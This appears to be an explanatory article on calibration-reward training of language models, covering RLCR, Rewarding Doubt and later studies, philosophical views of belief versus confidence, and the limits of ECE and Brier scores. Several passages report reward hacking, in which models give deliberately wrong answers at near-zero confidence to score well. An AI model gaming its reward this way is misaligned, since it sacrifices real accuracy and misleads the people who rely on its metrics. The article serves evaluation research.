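# What calibration-reward evaluations measure, and omit, about a language model's ability to recognise falsity

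## What do calibration-reward studies train, and what do they report?

Large language models answer questions fluently whether or not they have good grounds for the answer. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence in each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that the answer is correct. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives at confidence 0.7 are correct. A doctor or an analyst can then use the confidence to decide which answers to check.

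Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to state numerical confidence in their answers. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. In these studies the score includes a grade for the stated confidence, which makes it a calibration reward. The groups measure success with a few statistics, which have improved a great deal. But a model can state low confidence in a claim without judging it false. Someone who judges a claim false denies it, withdraws it or stops relying on it. Whether the usual statistics would reveal that a model with good confidence figures had lost the ability to make that judgement depends first on what the training rewards.

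### The reward

Most of these studies respond to a flaw in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard method for training reasoning models. RLVR gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. As MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains, a model that guesses correctly by chance gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to the answer. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both get 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and found that it stated 85 to 100 percent confidence across all questions and datasets.

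Their remedy uses a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a stated probability after the outcome comes in, and it is proper when its expected value is best at the true probability, so that shading the number up or down never pays. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected penalty is

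p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the second line contains q, and it vanishes when q = p. Honesty therefore gives the smallest penalty.

Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the correctness reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] stands for 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. At confidence 0.2 a right answer earns 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04. The worst outcome is a confident mistake, and a hesitant mistake costs almost nothing.

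A theorem in the same paper gives two properties of this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states the true chance that the answer is correct. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The first property follows from the calculation above, because the correctness reward does not depend on q. The second holds because the expected reward at q = p is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. For example, the expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 0.3 chance.

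Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that a finished answer either matches the reference or does not, so its objective chance of success is 0 or 1. A predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain, and p is the chance of success given those limits. The theorem thus makes the best confidence depend on whatever information the model uses about its answer, but it does not specify how much information that is.

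### Why the correctness term matters

Without the correctness reward, the expected penalty at honest confidence p is p(1 − p), which is 0 both when an answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering nonsense and stating confidence 0. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model they had already trained with RLVR and applying the Brier penalty alone to everything it wrote. Accuracy fell to zero, and the calibration statistics were perfect. This is an extreme example, but it shows that a useless model can have perfect calibration statistics.

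The theorem also holds only if, at every confidence q, the penalty on a correct answer minus the penalty on an incorrect answer is no greater than the correctness reward. For the Brier penalty, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, the other common choice, the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out what happens when the condition fails. With a logarithmic penalty added to a correctness reward of 1, a model gets more reward by giving a wrong answer with near-zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly, whenever its real chance of success is below about 0.65. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5. They call this confidence reward hacking, and they observed it in a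 model with 3 billion parameters. On the hardest questions of one reading dataset, the model scored 21.0 percent after correctness-only training, 20.3 percent with the RLCR reward, 9.6 percent with the doubled Brier penalty, and 2.0 percent with the logarithmic penalty. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the last two both reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Reward hacking does not always occur where the theory permits it. Damani and colleagues also trained a logarithmic version of RLCR on reading questions, and it was 59.5 percent accurate, compared with 62.1 percent for the Brier version. But in a toy task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution, the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time.

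### How RLCR was trained and what it achieved

The main RLCR experiments start from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of where it might have gone wrong, and finally its confidence in the answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 32 responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Responses also earn a reward for putting these parts in the required order.

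Damani and colleagues trained separate models on two datasets. The first contained 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in one third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. Much of the uncertainty was therefore already in the prompt before the model proposed an answer. The second dataset contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, drawn from the Big-Math collection.

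The studies report three statistics besides accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

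On HotpotQA the figures were these:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The RLVR model errs on 37 percent of questions and has an ECE of 0.37, as one would expect if it claimed near-certainty every time. It had no training in stating confidence, and the researchers obtained its confidence numbers by adding a request for one to its output. RLCR removes nearly all of the calibration error but lowers accuracy by about one point. It improves AUROC less, to 0.69, which means a wrong answer still receives higher confidence than a correct one in about three out of ten comparisons, counting ties as half.

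The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the RLVR model's solution and predicts whether the answer is correct. On HotpotQA it comes close to RLCR. On mathematics it separates right from wrong answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, although both have an ECE of 0.10. RLCR reached 0.78 only after a warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. So the solutions contained usable evidence about their correctness that RLCR without the warm-up did not fully reflect in its confidence.

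The gain comes mostly from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. Instructing the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis reached 0.09. RLCR also worked on two other open models, though unevenly. Relative to RLVR, it lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B. AUROC ended at 0.58 on both.

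### Rewarding Doubt: training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, a few months before RLCR, trains the model's confidence but not its answers. It uses the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one. This rule is also proper, since the expected score p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is highest at q = p. At confidence 0.9, a correct answer scores −0.11 and a wrong one −2.30; at 0.2, the scores are −1.61 and −0.22. Because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, the method clips confidence to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, so a wrong answer at full confidence scores about −6.9. Finally, the method rescales all scores to lie between −1 and 1.

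If the model could also choose its answers freely, it could hack this score in the way described above. Rewarding Doubt avoids this by having the model write its answer first. Training then treats the question and answer as fixed input and rewards only the confidence that follows, an integer from 0 to 10. Because the model cannot improve its score by choosing a worse answer, no correctness reward is necessary.

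The difference affects what training might do to a model's judgement. RLCR rewards the whole output, so it can change how the model reasons and which claims it makes, as well as the confidence number it gives at the end. Rewarding Doubt rewards only the number, so any change in how the model handles claims elsewhere would be a side effect.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as their main model and trained a small set of added weights with PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One run used trivia questions from TriviaQA without the supporting documents. Another used QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers each, and the model gave a confidence after every answer. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. On QAMPARI, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but AUROC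 rose only from 0.605 to 0.695. The researchers do not report a Brier score.

Rewarding Doubt was also compared with a probe, here a small classifier trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations rather than its words. On TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.019, slightly better than Rewarding Doubt, and an AUROC of 0.817, somewhat worse.

Damani and colleagues took an RLVR-trained model and applied the Brier penalty only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, this model had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. The researchers suspect that an RLVR model is a poor starting point for further training, so the comparison is only weak evidence against Rewarding Doubt, which trained only the confidence but started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

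### Earlier work and close relatives

Researchers used scoring rules in this kind of training before 2025. Tan and colleagues report that SaySelf, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2024, first fine-tunes a model on its observed rates of correctness and then applies reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. They also describe a method by Zhang and colleagues for longer texts, in which the model states a confidence for every sentence and receives a logarithmic reward that depends on whether a judge finds that sentence factually correct. Accuracy is a secondary goal in both methods.

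Two other approaches often appear in the same comparisons but use no proper scoring rule. LACIE trains a speaker model against a simulated listener and rewards it for expressing confidence in ways that lead the listener to accept correct answers and doubt incorrect ones. PPO-M and PPO-C address the tendency of reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, to favour confident-sounding answers. Both PPO variants change the reward so that confidence and correctness go together. Neither LACIE nor the PPO variants ensure that stating the true probability earns the highest expected reward, so good calibration would be an empirical result that no theorem guarantees. In the TriviaQA comparison by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, PPO-M and PPO-C had an ECE above 0.3, and LACIE had an ECE of 0.12, based on its developers' own figures.

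Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the RLCR reward in a different way. They suppose that each user sets a threshold t and wants an answer only if the model's confidence q is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and silence 2t − 1, so silence earns more when the user is stricter. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Giving extra weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a logarithmic variant. Under this derivation, the model's confidence is the strictest threshold at which it should still give an answer. However, the decision to withhold an answer comes from a rule that someone applies to the confidence afterwards.

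### What the 2026 studies add

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the right-or-wrong outcome with a precomputed target. They sample several answers to each question, measure how widely the answers differ in meaning, and convert that spread into a probability of error. Training then rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to the target. Each question has a single target, whichever answer the model gives. Even so, the method reached an ECE of 7.2 percent on trivia-style questions, against 15.7 percent for a model they trained with a Brier reward. The Brier-trained model had a slightly higher AUROC, 83.4 percent against 81.5 percent.

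Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the RLCR reward but also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, alongside its confidence in its answer. They penalise any gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is incorrect. Their method lowers ECE and the Brier score in their experiments, but the reward is no longer strictly proper. With both new penalties at weight 1, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct earns the highest expected reward when the model states a confidence of 0.4 in it. Some of the reduction in overconfidence may therefore come from the reward's incentive to understate confidence.

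Lee and Lee's experiments also show how much the figures depend on the choice of test questions. For RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, they measured an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.58 on mathematics, where Damani and colleagues had reported 0.10 and 0.67. Lee and Lee's average includes three sets of competition problems that Damani and colleagues' did not, which probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

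The main training set-ups compare as follows.

| Study | Reward for confidence | Models trained | Training data | Statistics besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Rewarding Doubt | Clipped logarithmic score, answer fixed | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 3B to 9B | TriviaQA; QAMPARI | ECE, AUROC |
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-8B | Modified HotpotQA; Big-Math | ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
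| Wu and colleagues, behaviourally calibrated RL | Same as RLCR; logarithmic variant | Qwen3-4B | DAPO-Math-17k | Smoothed ECE, Brier score, log-likelihood, AUROC, abstention measures |
| Jenane and colleagues | Distance to a target for each question | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA and Natural Questions | ECE, AUROC, rank correlation with the target |
| Tan and colleagues | Several schemes, including RLCR's | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 4 E2B | HotpotQA, modified HotpotQA, BigMath, DeepMath-103K | ECE, Brier score, AUROC, calibration bias |
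| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | RLCR plus confidence in the reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, a Llama-8B model | Big-Math; HotpotQA | ECE, Brier score, AUROC, risk–coverage area, reasoning measures |

The 2026 studies mostly keep the original three statistics and add others. Calibration bias is accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. The abstention measures of Wu and colleagues track how the balance of right to wrong answers improves when a threshold removes low-confidence answers. The area under the risk–coverage curve summarises a similar trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

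None of the six studies trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also tested much larger systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only prompted them to state their confidence. On a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved 68 percent of the problems and the small model about 40 percent. This shows that a small model can learn to rank its own answers well, but not what the same training would do to a large one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute their limit on model size to computing resources and expect similar results at larger scale. Damani and colleagues, however, think the tendency to game a hackable reward depends partly on model size, and they consider larger models more prone to give deliberately wrong answers when only calibration earns a reward.

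## What would it mean for a model to lose the sense that a claim is false?

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.05. The low confidence is appropriate, since the capital is Canberra. The user then asks for help planning a visit to the Australian parliament, and the model drafts an itinerary with a hotel in Sydney. When asked for the capital again, it repeats "Sydney" with the same confidence. This model gives false claims low confidence but otherwise treats them like any other claim.

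Calibration training could make an ordinary model lose the sense that a claim is false. This is a hypothesis for testing the metrics, and no established finding shows that it has happened to any trained model. If a model could lose this sense and still have good confidence figures, then those figures do not measure it. A model that never rejected false claims had no such sense to lose, so a test for the loss has to compare the same model before and after training.

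Under RLCR, a wrong answer given with confidence 0 is not penalised, and the model gets no extra reward for withdrawing the answer or adding that it is false. But the correctness reward does encourage the model to reject false candidates while reasoning. Asked for Australia's capital, a model that considers Sydney, notices the mistake and switches to Canberra gets a higher reward than one that submits Sydney with low confidence. Rewarding Doubt does not encourage either behaviour, because it fixes the answer before it trains the confidence.

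### The graded view

On the graded view, falsity is the bottom of the confidence scale. Confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 1, so a confidence of q that the claim is true is also a confidence of 1 − q that it is false. On the scale Bani-Harouni and colleagues use, 0 means that the model is certain the answer is incorrect, and 10 means that it is certain the answer is correct. When an answer is wrong, the model scores best by giving a confidence of 0. It would be odd if training that rewards a model for recognising its wrong answers also removed its sense that they are wrong.

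The graded view can also explain action. Suppose that asserting a claim does 1 unit of good if the claim is true and 9 units of harm if it is false. At confidence q, the expected value of asserting it is q − 9(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.9. If the stakes of denying it are the same, denial has positive expected value only when q is below 0.1, and in between it is better to do neither. The choice between assertion, silence and denial follows from the confidence and the stakes. The cut-offs should change with the stakes, so someone might reasonably send a postcard to a half-remembered address but not a passport.

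In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) wanted science to assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Probabilists in his tradition object that outright belief discards information. Someone who records two claims with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.9999 simply as "believed" can no longer tell which deserves the larger bet.

However, the graded view rests on two assumptions that may not hold for a language model. The first is that confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 1. Probabilities must, but a model writes its confidence as text, and the rewards in these studies are never based on comparing the two numbers. The second is that confidence guides conduct. Lara Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* explains that philosophers have long tied degrees of confidence to betting. On one definition, a person's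 confidence in a claim is the price they would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. By that standard, a model that states 0.05 for Sydney and then plans the trip around Sydney does not really have a confidence of 0.05. So the model in the example is also at fault on the graded view, and whether real models resemble it is an empirical question.

### The categorical view

On the categorical view, judging a claim false differs in kind from assigning it a low probability. Buchak describes belief as ruling out the possibilities in which the claim is false. If the claim turns out false, the believer was wrong, but someone with 0.9 confidence in it was not wrong in the same sense, because they had allowed for that outcome.

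The same holds at the other end of the scale. A model that states a probability of 0.05 that Sydney is the capital still allows that it might be, and has neither denied the claim nor withdrawn its answer. Denying a claim, withdrawing it and refusing to reason from it are all-or-nothing acts, and a probability alone doesn't determine whether a model should do any of them. The calculation above led to these acts only because it also used stakes and a rule for choosing, and a model might lack the rule or fail to apply it.

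The simplest way to reconcile the two views is the Lockean thesis, which says that believing a claim means having confidence in it at or above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, a model judges a claim false when its confidence in the claim is 0.05 or less. The model would then have no separate judgement of falsity to lose, because its confidence in a claim would determine whether it judged the claim false.

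The best-known objection to the Lockean view comes from lotteries. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. The Lockean therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win. If a rational person should also believe the conjunction of their beliefs, the Lockean ends up believing a contradiction. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction.

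In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva surveys three sources of trouble for the thesis. Two of them are lotteries and the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Lockeans can answer both by giving up the rule that anyone who believes each of several claims must also believe them all together. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, build on Richard Foley's version of the thesis and use the two paradoxes to work out how belief should relate to confidence.

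Giving up the rule creates a problem for any system that reasons in long chains. Twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, have only about a 0.36 probability of all being true. A threshold can determine which claims to accept individually, but not which of them can safely be used together as premises in the same argument.

### Buchak's argument from evidence and blame

Buchak's argument is based on the third problem Silva lists, merely statistical evidence, and does not require beliefs to combine. She compares two court cases. In one, a blue bus hits a car at night, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the city's blue buses. In the other, a green bus hits a car, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and a witness who is right 75 percent of the time says the bus was the Green Bus Company's. Confidence that the company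 is responsible should be 0.8 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Yet most courts would refuse to find against the Blue Bus Company on that evidence, while Buchak expects that the Green Bus Company would lose. She thinks ordinary belief follows the same pattern. The stakes are the same in both cases, so letting the confidence threshold for belief vary with the stakes does not solve the problem.

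Buchak's explanation is that belief and confidence respond to different features of the evidence. Suppose a phone is stolen and there are two suspects. One suspect may look guilty because he stole it, but he would belong to a group with a high rate of theft whether he stole it or not. Both facts can justify high confidence that he did it, but only the guilty look supports believing it. A set of probabilities need not record which evidence depends on the event in this way, so Buchak concludes that no formula can derive belief from confidence alone.

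In one of Buchak's examples, a game-show contestant thinks that a rival who hates her will choose the winner. Her confidence that she will win is 0.05, and she believes that she will not. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide instead. Her confidence falls to 0.01, but she now believes only that she will almost certainly not win. If Buchak is right about this case, a person can become less confident in a claim and yet stop judging it false.

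She also argues that people need outright belief to hold one another responsible. Someone who believes, with 99 percent confidence, that a person shoplifted a candy bar feels slightly indignant. Someone with 20 percent confidence that a person stole from a hungry orphan withholds indignation, even if multiplying the chance of guilt by the seriousness of the offence gives a larger number than in the first case. On her view, belief determines whether to blame someone, and the seriousness of the act determines how much. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, also connects belief to blame and inquiry, and uses this to explain how a belief about someone can wrong them when a degree of confidence cannot.

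A defender of the graded view can reply that blaming people on statistics alone is unfair, which is a reason not to do it. Buchak answers that high enough confidence would outweigh the unfairness, whereas she thinks it wrong to blame someone for theft even if 99.9 percent of people in their group steal. The defender can still say that belief requires complete certainty, a view Buchak sets aside at the outset, or that our practices of blame are mistaken. She finds the revisions this would require unattractive, but that is a moral judgement, and someone who does not share it can keep the graded view.

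Buchak writes about rational people, and none of this shows that a language model needs beliefs. But if her argument is right, we could have a complete and accurate set of a model's confidences and still not know which claims it treats as false. Otherwise, we could work this out from the confidences, but only if they behave like probabilities and guide what the model does. Either way, finding out requires testing what the model does with particular claims.

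### Four abilities and an internal question

The most basic ability is to rate the claim and not just the question. If the proposed answer to the question about Australia changes from Canberra to Sydney, confidence should fall. A model that has learned that it gets half of such questions right might state 0.5 for either answer. Like the case against the Blue Bus Company, that figure rests on how often claims of a certain type are true, not on whether this one is. On the graded view, a model may use such evidence when it has nothing better. But a model that can tell Canberra from Sydney and still gives both the same number fails to use evidence it has.

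A model should also treat a claim and its denial as exclusive. If it gives 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it should give 0.1 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", and it should not affirm both. The two confidences must add up to exactly 1, so a model that gives 0.1 to each has failed even though neither number is high. Comparing rival answers is a weaker test, because Sydney and Melbourne can both be wrong and their confidences need only add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves this weaker kind of consistency, with models less often giving high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

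Separating false claims from disputed or unanswerable ones is harder, because all three can receive the same confidence score. Sydney is not the capital of Australia, scholars dispute whether Christopher Marlowe had a hand in Shakespeare's *Henry VI* plays, and nobody can find out whether Napoleon ate exactly 9,412 meals before he turned ten. A careful forecaster might give the claim about Marlowe a middling score, though a sceptic could reasonably go very low. The claim about Sydney deserves a score near 0, and so does the claim about Napoleon, because almost any exact figure would be wrong. But only the claim about Sydney should be flatly denied and corrected.

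On the graded view, we can tell the two claims apart by where the model's remaining confidence goes. For Australia, nearly all of it goes to Canberra, while for Napoleon it is spread over thousands of other numbers. On the categorical view, the difference is explicit, because the model denies the Australia claim and says that nobody knows whether the Napoleon claim is true. A test could use either kind of evidence, but a single confidence score for a single answer provides neither.

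Finally, the model should act on its judgement. Once it has rated "Sydney is the capital" at 0.05, it should deny the claim when asked, retract any earlier assertion of it, and not rely on it when planning. A fair test has to allow for stakes, because it is sometimes sensible to act on an unlikely possibility, as when a person carries an umbrella for a 5 percent chance of rain. It also has to let the model assume a false claim for the sake of argument or in fiction. The model fails if it presents a conclusion as true when that conclusion depends on a claim it rates near 0 and the stakes don't explain why.

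A model could have some of these abilities without the others. It might always identify Canberra, rather than Sydney, as Australia's capital, yet still plan a trip to the capital around Sydney. Or it might deny every false claim a user asks about, yet assign inconsistent probabilities to claims and their negations. A single score for "recognising falsity" would hide such differences, so each ability needs its own test.

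Whether the model's internal states distinguish true claims from false ones is a separate question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe two older techniques that come close to answering it. One prompts a model to judge its own answer "true" or "false" and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two words. The other is the kind of probe they compared with their own method. Only the probe uses the model's internal states, since the two probabilities are part of its output.

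The internal and behavioural results need not agree. Training could change what a model writes while leaving the distinction intact inside it, so that a probe would separate Canberra from Sydney but the itinerary would still lead to Sydney. The model would then have stopped using information it still had, which further training might correct more easily than if the information were gone. A probe could also fail because it is too simple to find a distinction that the model uses. Probe results therefore cannot replace behavioural tests, though they can help explain why a model fails them.

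## Would expected calibration error or the Brier score reveal the loss?

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score use only two values for each test question, the model's stated confidence and a 1 or 0 for whether its answer was correct. A model that stopped treating claims as false would therefore score differently only if its answers or confidences changed. Even then, its score might stay the same, because each metric reduces these values to a single number, and very different sets of values can produce the same number.

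### The two formulas

To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both use ten bins. In each bin they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over the ten bins. N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence.

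The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.3, of which 20 are right. The model is overconfident by 0.1 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.1 in the second, so its ECE is 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.21.

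The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, that the Brier score has three parts. Group the answers by the exact confidence stated. Let qₖ be the confidence in group k, aₖ the share of its answers that are correct, wₖ its share of all answers, and a the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)
= calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

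The proof starts with the average penalty within a group, which is (qₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ) by the same algebra that makes honest confidence the best choice under the Brier penalty. The average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) over all groups equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of aₖ, and that variance is the resolution.

In the example, the calibration error is 0.01, the resolution is 0.04 and the base-rate uncertainty is 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. Calibration error measures much the same thing as ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong.

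Of the Brier score's three parts, resolution is the most relevant to recognising falsity, because a model that gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones has some resolution. ECE does not measure resolution.

### A model that always says 0.6

A model that gets 60 percent of its answers right and states a confidence of 0.6 every time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy agree. Its resolution is also 0, so its Brier score is the base-rate uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

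This constant forecaster gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence, yet its ECE is perfect. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that a model that always states moderate confidence could look well calibrated under ECE without separating certain cases from uncertain ones. They raised this point when testing their TriviaQA-trained model on commonsense questions, where training left ECE almost unchanged but clearly improved AUROC. Tan and colleagues also report AUROC because a model can reach zero ECE merely by matching its confidence to its overall accuracy.

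Rewarding Doubt reports an ECE of 0.023 on TriviaQA, one of the best published figures. But a model with the same 63.1 percent accuracy that gave a confidence of 6 out of 10 for every answer would have an ECE of 0.031. The trained model's AUROC of 0.859 and its much wider spread of confidences than before training show that it is not a constant forecaster, but the ECE alone could not show this.

The constant forecaster is a realistic danger because a model has to learn only its average accuracy, which training supplies thousands of times. A calibration reward does favour a model that does better than this, since any gain in resolution lowers the Brier penalty. We can calculate how much RLCR improved on the constant forecaster.

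### How much of RLCR's improvement is resolution?

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA is 62.1 percent. If it assigned 62.1 percent confidence to every answer, its Brier score would be 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. Its actual score of 0.21 is lower (better) by about 0.025, or 11 percent.

The model trained with RLVR had a Brier score of 0.37, almost exactly what Murphy's formula gives for a model that always claims certainty and is right 63 percent of the time. Such a model has a calibration error of 0.37² = 0.137, no resolution, and a base-rate uncertainty of 0.233. Roughly 0.135 of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore comes from no longer claiming certainty, which a model could achieve by learning a single confidence level to state for every answer. Only the remaining 0.025 required stating more confidence in some answers than in others.

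The table gives the same comparison for the other methods that Damani and colleagues tested on HotpotQA. The last two columns are calculated from their rounded figures, so each percentage could be off by about two points from rounding alone.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecaster's Brier score | Improvement on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 | −59% |
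| RLVR, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.233 | −54% |
| RLVR with a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.233 | −3% |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.233 | 6% |
| Brier penalty on analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.236 | −2% |
| RLCR with a logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.241 | 9% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 11% |

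In these experiments, the model that received the Brier penalty only on its analysis and confidence came closest to constant forecasting. Its ECE and Brier score were both far better than RLVR's, but a constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored slightly better still on both. Its AUROC was close to chance.

RLCR's own improvement is modest but probably real. Damani and colleagues tested on 1,000 questions and report a 95 percent margin of error of 0.01 either way for the Brier score, less than half the 0.025 gap. The improvement is larger on the modified version of HotpotQA, which matches the training data. The model was 44.4 percent accurate there, and its Brier score of 0.19 was 23 percent better than the 0.247 of a constant forecaster. But many of those questions lacked a paragraph needed for the answer, and a model can lower its confidence because the paragraph is missing, without assessing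 whether any particular answer is false.

The mathematics results show that ECE tracks resolution poorly. On held-out problems from Big-Math, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.05 and nearly the same accuracy. But RLCR's Brier score was 0.18, about 16 percent better than a constant forecaster's, and the classifier's was 0.16, about 25 percent better.

### Would a better calibration measure help?

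One well-known flaw of ECE is that errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds 50 answers at 0.62, of which 72 percent are correct, and 50 at 0.68, of which 58 percent are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the model is more confident in the answers that are less often right. Using fewer bins makes such cancellation more likely. With a single bin, ECE is the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, which is the size of the calibration bias that Tan and colleagues report.

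Using more bins makes ECE noisier. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, with its confidence spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin has only 100 answers, so accuracy will differ from confidence by chance, and the expected ECE is about 0.03. RLCR achieved the same ECE on HotpotQA with a test of this size, which is about as low as can be expected for a model with varied confidences. A constant forecaster puts all 1,000 answers in one bin, where chance errors average out, so its expected ECE is only about 0.01. On a finite test, ECE therefore tends to be slightly lower for the less informative model.

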